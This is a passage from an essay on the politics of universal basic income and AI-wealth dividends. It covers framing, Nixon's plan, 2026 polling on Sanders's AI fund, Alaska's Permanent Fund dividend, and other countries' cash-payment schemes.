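No trial took place where machines did most of the work. In 1975, employers in Dauphin had to hire people and could not respond to higher wages by renting an AI system. A trial that paid everyone in a town where call centres were installing AI would be more informative about an automated economy, especially if it recorded which jobs employers stopped advertising.

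## Winning voters and keeping the payment in place

A government can introduce a basic income only if enough voters accept it, and later governments must keep paying it for people to be able to plan around the money. How supporters describe the scheme affects both whether voters accept it and whether it lasts, because each description creates different expectations about who should be paid and how much.

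### Five ways to describe the payment

| Description | Main appeal | What it commits supporters to |
|---|---|---|
| Relief for the poor | Compassion at a low cost | Paying only people with low incomes, and checking those incomes |
| Freedom | Independence from employers and officials | A payment people can live on, with no duty to work |
| Insurance against job loss | Fear of automation | Paying people who lose work, and probably more to those who lose more |
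| Dividend on a shared inheritance | Fairness | Equal payments to everyone, which rise and fall with profits |
| Ownership | The security of property | Giving people assets, including the risk of losses |

Politicians often give a scheme a name that fits a different kind of scheme. In April 2026 Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, proposed taxing large AI companies to help workers displaced by their products. He called this an "AI dividend", according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). But a dividend goes to every owner, whether or not she has lost a job, so a payment for displaced workers is insurance.

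Insurance would distribute money very differently from a flat guarantee. If it replaced half of lost pay, a designer who earned $100,000 would get $50,000, a cleaner who earned $24,000 would get $12,000, and a graduate who never found a first job would get nothing. Officials would also have to decide whether AI had caused each loss. Democratic strategists have nevertheless tested this approach. A video script in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes a promise of a new job for anyone who loses one to AI and protection for incomes up to $250,000.

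Describing the payment as a dividend or a form of ownership avoids presenting the recipient as someone in need. The American writer Matt Bruenig points out that rich people already live on income they do not work for, and that a UBI would only spread such income evenly (McFarland, 2017). Varoufakis goes further in his World Economic Forum article, arguing that a basic income cannot be legitimate if it works by "taxing Jill to pay Jack". He wants returns on capital to fund it. Many supporters may not realize that calling the payment a dividend therefore limits how it can be funded. If a tax on wages funds most of an "AI dividend", opponents can fairly call it a transfer between workers.

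### How Nixon's plan became welfare

Widerquist's *The Deep and Enduring History of Universal Basic Income* identifies three waves of support for basic income. The United States came closest to a negative income tax during the second, in the 1960s and 1970s. In August 1969 President Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four. The family could have earned $720 before the payment began to fall, by 50 cents for each further dollar. A family that earned $2,000 would have received $960, and the payment would have reached zero at $3,920. Only families with children would have qualified, and adults who could work would have had to accept a job or training, except mothers of young children.

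Most of the newly eligible people lived in working families, which the existing programme largely excluded. Nixon still presented the plan as welfare reform. He told television viewers that the country needed "workfare" and insisted that his floor under incomes was not a guaranteed income. The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970 and 1971, but it failed in the Senate in 1972.

The sociologist Brian Steensland argues in *The Failed Welfare Revolution* (2008) that the plan failed largely because it put working families and welfare recipients in the same programme. Americans were used to separating poor people they thought deserved help from those they thought did not. The plan did not make this distinction, so many people saw it as expanding welfare to workers who had never wanted to be on it. Yeung (2022), in *Can Conservatives Be Persuaded?*, cites Steensland and blames the defeat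 on white working-class conservatives. But welfare-rights campaigners also opposed the plan, because they thought the payment far too low and objected to the work rule, and some liberal senators voted with the conservatives.

Congress's next steps support Steensland's account. In 1972 it created a guaranteed income for elderly, blind or disabled people, whom few voters expected to work. In 1975 it created the earned income tax credit for people who did work. Congress thus covered the two groups that voters considered deserving and left out other poor adults.

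The history of poor relief also counted against Nixon's plan. His adviser Martin Anderson gave him a paper on the Speenhamland wage top-ups. According to Reason's *The Indestructible Idea of the Basic Income*, a royal commission's verdict against the top-ups influenced thinkers from Marx to Mises, and scholars have challenged it only fairly recently. A scheme that supporters describe as relief faces the same arguments. Heller (2018) observed that basic income had come back into fashion and faced the same questions as Nixon's plan, starting with whether the public would accept it.

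### Whether a shared inheritance justifies equal shares

Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that Senator Sanders introduced his bill by arguing that AI rests on knowledge the public created and not on the ingenuity of a few executives. He avoids presenting the bill as relief. More than 1,000 people have signed *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, which uses the same argument for a basic income. The signatories include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They promise to put some of their own AI earnings into cash programmes and similar work, though the pledge sets no amount.

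The pledge combines two arguments that lead to different shares. The first is that everyone helped to make AI by writing, drawing or composing the material that companies used to train it. If the payment is a reward for that work, people who contributed more should get more. If one author wrote 91 of 100 pages of training text and nine other people wrote one page each, a payment for work would give that author 91% of the money and a newborn child nothing. Santens replies that nobody can measure contributions, but rough differences are easy to see. A photographer with 50,000 pictures online has supplied more than someone who has never used the internet.

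The second argument is that AI depends on an inheritance, such as language and mathematics, that nobody alive today created. This supports equal shares much better than the first argument does, because no living person has a stronger claim than any other to what earlier generations created.

Even so, the claim does not show how much AI companies owe. A company that uses algebra leaves just as much algebra for everyone else, so it has not taken anyone's share. The claim is stronger where a company earns rent because rivals cannot copy its model or get enough chips. It also applies to drug makers and banks, which use inherited knowledge too. The inheritance belongs to all humanity. Divided among the world's population, the $350 billion that Sanders's fund could pay out each year would come to about $43 a person, compared with $1,030 if it went only to Americans.

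People who accept the argument may also prefer to divide the money by need. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose the reason that AI is built on human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose the use of their data. But 55% thought a fund with a limited budget should give larger amounts to fewer people in genuine need. If Sanders's $350 billion went only to the poorest fifth of Americans, each would receive about $5,150.

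The respondents were internet users, two-thirds of them under 35, and the question about need concerned a global fund, so the survey is weak evidence about American voters. It does suggest that convincing people of the shared inheritance will not be enough to convince them that shares should be equal. Supporters also need the practical argument for equal shares, which is that any formula based on need or contribution requires officials to judge people, who may then dispute the result.

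### How much the wording changes opinion

Americans know the policy best as universal basic income (UBI). The Jain Family Institute (2022) attributes this partly to Yang's 2020 campaign, although he called his plan for $1,000 a month a "freedom dividend". Conservatives are the main opponents. In a 2020 Pew Research Center poll that Yeung cites, 72% of liberals favoured a UBI and 84% of conservatives opposed it. Several researchers have tested whether a different description could win conservatives over.

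Yeung wrote two descriptions of UBI to appeal to conservatives. One emphasized that UBI gives everyone a fair start and leaves people responsible for what they do with it, and the other that it limits government and cuts bureaucracy. Neither mentioned parties or race. Yeung randomly assigned Americans to read one of the descriptions and used their answers to ten policy statements to identify the conservatives. The conservatives remained strongly opposed after reading either description and gave the same reasons as before. Most of them associated UBI with the Democratic Party, even though many had never heard of the policy.

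*Narratives of freedom reduce conservative opposition to a universal basic income policy* reports a more hopeful result from three online experiments with 1,895 Americans. Telling people that the payment was universal and unconditional was not enough to produce support across parties, but a story about freedom reduced conservatives' opposition. Both findings can be true, because freedom is a different appeal from either of Yeung's, and opposition can fall while most conservatives remain opposed. The experiments also used participants who were easy to recruit rather than a representative sample.

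In a real campaign, voters would also hear from opponents. Jordan, Ferguson and Haglin (2022), in *Measuring and Framing Support for Universal Basic Income*, found that arguments against a UBI moved opinion more than arguments for it, whether they concerned values or policy details. They expect more campaigning on UBI to widen the gap between the parties. A good name may therefore help a little-known proposal but matter less once opponents start to advertise.

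In conjoint experiments, researchers show people pairs of schemes that differ at random in several features, such as the amount, the conditions and the tax that pays for it, and ask which they prefer. Comparing choices across many pairs shows how much each feature raises or lowers support. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Clau Dermont ran such an experiment in Finland and Switzerland, published in 2020, and found that support depended on the design. So even if half the public supports "a basic income" in a poll, a politician can't assume they would support her particular scheme.

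### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The most quoted result of the year came from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The pollster told 849 American adults that a senator had proposed making AI companies put half of their stock into a fund "owned by the American public", and 69% supported the proposal. Another 841 adults saw the same question with Bernie Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported the proposal. The five-point gap could be due to chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the results by party. When the question didn't name Sanders, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans were in favour. Republican support was 48% when it did.

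These figures are remarkably high for a plan to take half of an industry, but the question did not mention who would lose, and respondents could not answer "don't know". It also used the phrase "owned by the American public", which sounds better than "owned by the government". The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists the effect of the wording among the objections to the result. A CNBC poll in July had found voters wary of government ownership of companies, according to Opinion Today (2026). People may like a public stake in AI and dislike government ownership without noticing that a public stake usually involves government ownership.

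Support for sharing the money is also broad. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 62% of Republicans held this view. Most groups' first choice was cash from a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults leaned towards ownership stakes and retraining. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could pick as many policies as they liked. A tax-funded AI dividend came first, but only 40% picked it, and 37% picked free retraining.

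A basic income gets less support when people can compare it with jobs. The table includes a Gallup poll from 1968, the year before Nixon's proposal, and figures that Data for Progress posted for programmes funded by a tax on AI companies.

| Survey | Choose or support work | Choose or support income | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1968 | 78% | 36% | Separate questions |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 54% | 17% | One choice |
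| Data for Progress | 74% | 59% | Separate questions |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 64 countries | 52% | 39% | One choice |

The Blue Rose result comes from 6,594 Americans who chose between "good-paying jobs", direct income support and no intervention. Even among Kamala Harris voters, only 21% chose income support. The word "good-paying" makes the jobs more attractive, and the question did not say what jobs the government would create or how many people it could employ.

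People seem to prefer jobs even in a world that does not need them. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. The most popular form of ownership was for every citizen to own an equal share of the machines. Yet respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, because they thought that work provides dignity and purpose. This is awkward for campaigners who present the payment as freedom from work, but less of a problem for shared ownership, since a person can own shares and have a job.

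### When people hear the price

In most of the 2026 polls, either AI companies would fund the payment or no source of funding was given. Support for a basic income has usually fallen when a question mentions a cost to the respondent. In a 2017 Ipsos MORI poll in Britain, 49% supported a basic income in principle, 30% if it meant higher taxes, and 22% if it meant both higher taxes and cuts to existing benefits. Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, found that support fell from almost 70% to 35% when it told people that income taxes would have to rise.

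Swiss voters rejected a basic income in June 2016, with about 77% against. The proposal did not set an amount or a source of funding, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult, and the government warned of large tax increases and spending cuts. By comparison, Verasight's *More Americans support Universal Basic Income than oppose it* (2023) found 60% support for a federal basic income when the question mentioned neither an amount nor a tax.

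Americans are much more willing to have companies pay for a basic income than to pay for it themselves. In a survey that Gallup and Northeastern University published in 2018, 48% supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Of these supporters, 80% wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46%, or about 22% of all respondents, would pay more themselves.

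CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) is the best evidence that some support can survive criticism. Its respondents read a short argument for and against each of 79 economic policies before choosing a side, and 61 still had more supporters than opponents. Training and other labour policies did best, clearly ahead of income support and ownership schemes. But one sentence of opposition is much milder than a campaign funded by the companies that would lose half their stock. Sanders expects such a campaign, and told reporters that AI companies could spend huge sums to defeat candidates who favour regulation (Fortune, 2026).

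None of these polls included information on how a share levy would affect respondents' own savings. More than half of Americans own some shares, often through a retirement fund that includes Nvidia and Microsoft. In a fairer poll, respondents would learn that the plan could halve the value of any AI shares they own and might pay each person about $1,000 a year in return. Most people would still gain, because rich households own most of the shares, but they might not believe it.

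Opinion could also change quickly if jobs disappear. Polling by The Argument suggests that voters would support a basic income or a jobs guarantee if AI caused the widespread harm that people fear, but The Argument cautions that few respondents have thought the question through. People's Policy Project reports in *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) that far more Democratic voters support than oppose public ownership and operation of AI, but it doubts that politicians should choose policies by poll.

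### The alliance of 2026

In June 2026 several people who rarely agree called for the public to own part of the AI industry. Sanders announced his 50% levy at the start of the month. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, also wanted the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity (Fortune, 2026). Trump told reporters that a stake would be "almost" a partnership with the public and would "make 'em rich" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI had privately pitched the idea to the administration for months before Sanders's announcement (Fortune, 2026).

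Sanders, people in the industry and the White House have all discussed a stake in the companies, but they agree on little else. Sanders wants half of each company, with votes, board seats and payments to the public. People in the industry have talked about 1 to 5%. The White House has not said how large a stake it wants or what it would do with it. Soon after Sanders's plan came out, Altman asked to meet him, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026). Sanders said they had a good discussion, but that the companies' interests were not aligned with those of ordinary Americans.

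A small voluntary stake would satisfy Altman and perhaps Trump, but give Sanders almost nothing he asked for. The 5% of OpenAI that the company reportedly offered was worth about $125 per American. At a payout rate of 5%, that would pay each person about $6 a year. A small stake could also make a larger one less likely, because politicians could say that the public already owns part of AI.

Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, sees a deeper division between people who want to give the public an income and those who want to give it ownership. Altman, who once funded a trial that paid people $1,000 a month, has moved from the first group to the second and now argues for "universal basic wealth". Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and favours "pre-distribution", which gives people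 a share of the wealth at the start instead of taxing income later. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* suggests that pre-distribution could unite Bannon and Vice-President J. D. Vance with a new generation of Democrats. They might unite behind the slogan, but they would still have to agree on who votes the shares.

Opponents are just as varied. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dislikes government stakes in companies but admits that Bernie Sanders's proposal appeals even to conservatives, according to Ma (2026). On the far left, *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (Blake, 2026) calls it a public-private partnership to bail out the technology giants. Blake has a point that a government with half the shares would have a strong reason to keep the companies from failing, although the bill forbids using the fund for bailouts. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign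 Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) shares the senator's concern about billionaires' power but argues that there are better ways to limit it.

Other critics on the left want jobs programmes. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues that companies get a tax break when they replace workers with robots, because they no longer pay payroll tax for those workers. He would tax AI and use the money to employ people in care, teaching and construction, as the Works Progress Administration did in the 1930s. The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party, likewise offers union jobs in health care and green infrastructure. The polls suggest this would be the more popular programme. But it would not give anyone capital, and if machines became better at these jobs too, the government would be paying people to do work that machines could do more cheaply.

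### How Alaska's dividend became part of the budget

Alaska has called its payment a dividend for longer than anywhere else. In 1976, as oil was about to flow from the North Slope, the state's voters amended its constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The amendment requires at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and certain other mineral revenues to go into the fund, and allows the legislature to spend the earnings but not the principal.

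Governor Jay Hammond, a Republican, wanted to pay some of those earnings to residents, partly to give them a reason to defend the fund from politicians. His first plan paid $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959, so someone who had lived there the whole time would have received about 20 times as much as a new arrival. The US Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982 because it treated newer residents unequally. Alaska then paid everyone the same amount, starting with $1,000 that year.

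The law required the state to add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21% of the total and divide half of that among eligible residents. If the fund had earned $20 billion in five years, the state would have divided $2.1 billion, or $3,500 for each of 600,000 people. Averaging over five years kept one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

Alaska's governors and legislators followed the dividend formula for more than 30 years. In 1999 they asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings for public services, and about 83% said no. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, so for most residents the dividend was the most visible thing the state did with its oil money.

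Then oil prices fell. In 2016 the state had a deficit of billions of dollars, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The veto worked like a tax of roughly $4,100 on each family of four, which was about 20% of a $20,000 income but 2% of a $200,000 income. An income tax could have raised the same money mostly from better-off families.

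A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor. It held that the constitution protects the fund's principal, but that the dividend formula, though still law, did not oblige the state to pay. The legislature must appropriate money for the dividend each year, as it does for other spending, and the governor can veto it.

In 2018 the legislature began to use the fund's earnings for public services too. It capped its annual draw at about 5% of the fund's average value, which protects the fund, but set no amount for the dividend. Every year since, legislators have had to choose between larger dividends and more money for schools, police and roads. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a full dividend under the old formula, but the legislature has usually paid much less.

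| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The payments in 2022 and 2024 included extra money for energy costs. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 payment was worth slightly less than the previous low, the $331 paid in 1984. Under the old formula, it would have been about $3,800.

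Calling the payment a dividend gave it some protection. Alaska has paid it every year since 1982, under governors of both parties, and no legislature has dared to limit it to the poor. But the label did not protect the amount, and it may even have made cuts easier to defend, because companies reduce their dividends when money is short and few people expect a dividend to stay fixed like a pension. Hammond was right that residents would defend the fund, which has grown to more than $80 billion, but their share of its earnings has shrunk.

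### Iran, Mongolia and the Marshall Islands

Iran's cash payment lost most of its value without any vote or veto to reduce it, because the law did not link it to prices. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of subsidized fuel and bread and began paying almost every resident 455,000 rials a month in compensation. This was about $45 a person, and it raised a typical household's income by more than a quarter. By early 2022 the payment had lost about nine-tenths of its purchasing power. The government then replaced it with larger payments that excluded the richest tenth of the population.

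Mongolia's parties competed in the 2008 election by promising citizens cash from the country's mines. The government set up a Human Development Fund the next year and began paying every citizen in 2010. It soon settled on 21,000 tugriks a month, about $17. Mining revenue did not yet cover the payments, so the state borrowed against future mineral sales. The universal payments ended in 2012, when the money ran short.

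Mongolia also gave citizens shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state-owned coal company. The shares paid nothing for years and were hard to sell, so at first the monthly cash payments looked like the better deal. But citizens still held the shares after the cash payments stopped, and around 2020 the company began to pay dividends on them. The shares give citizens a legal claim to part of the dividends, whereas recipients of the monthly cash had no such claim once the payments stopped. The state still controls the company and decides how much it pays out, so citizens have little say over the amount.

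The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, started a national basic income in November 2025 that pays each resident citizen about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States finances under a treaty, partly because of the damage from American nuclear tests. The fund holds more than $1.3 billion, so the payments take roughly 2.5% of its value a year, which a diversified fund can probably sustain. Having a foreign partner and a separate trust makes it harder for one government to spend the capital. It is too early to tell whether these arrangements also protect the payment, and a country without such a treaty could not copy them.

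### What a later government can undo

Alaska's constitutional ban on spending the fund's principal has lasted longer than any other protection. Any change to it must pass both houses of the legislature by a two-thirds vote and then be approved by the voters. Proposals to add the dividend to the constitution have failed to get that majority because legislators do not want to promise money that schools may need. The Supreme Court's 1982 ruling also still stands, so a state that pays a dividend cannot easily pay newcomers less.

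A federal dividend would start with less protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right to their future Social Security benefits, even though they have paid a special tax for them. Congress could therefore reduce a basic income by passing an ordinary law. Sanders's bill would make a cut even easier, since Congress would decide each year how to split the fund's payout between people and services, the same choice that has shrunk Alaska's dividend.

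The bill's drafters could make the payment automatic, which would not make it permanent but would require the people who want to cut it to win a vote. Social Security pays every month without a new vote, so anyone who wants to cut it has to get a law through both houses of Congress and past the president. In Alaska, defenders of the dividend need a majority every year, and one veto is enough to defeat them.

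The law would also have to set how the payment changes over time. Social Security benefits rise automatically with prices, which has protected retirees from the kind of inflation that eroded Iran's cash payments. A fund cannot safely promise the same. If a $7 trillion fund paid out $350 billion a year and its shares then lost half their value, keeping the payment at $350 billion would take 10% of the fund a year and could exhaust it. A payment of 5% of the fund's average value over the previous five years would fall more slowly than the shares and leave the capital intact, but recipients would still have to manage on less money.
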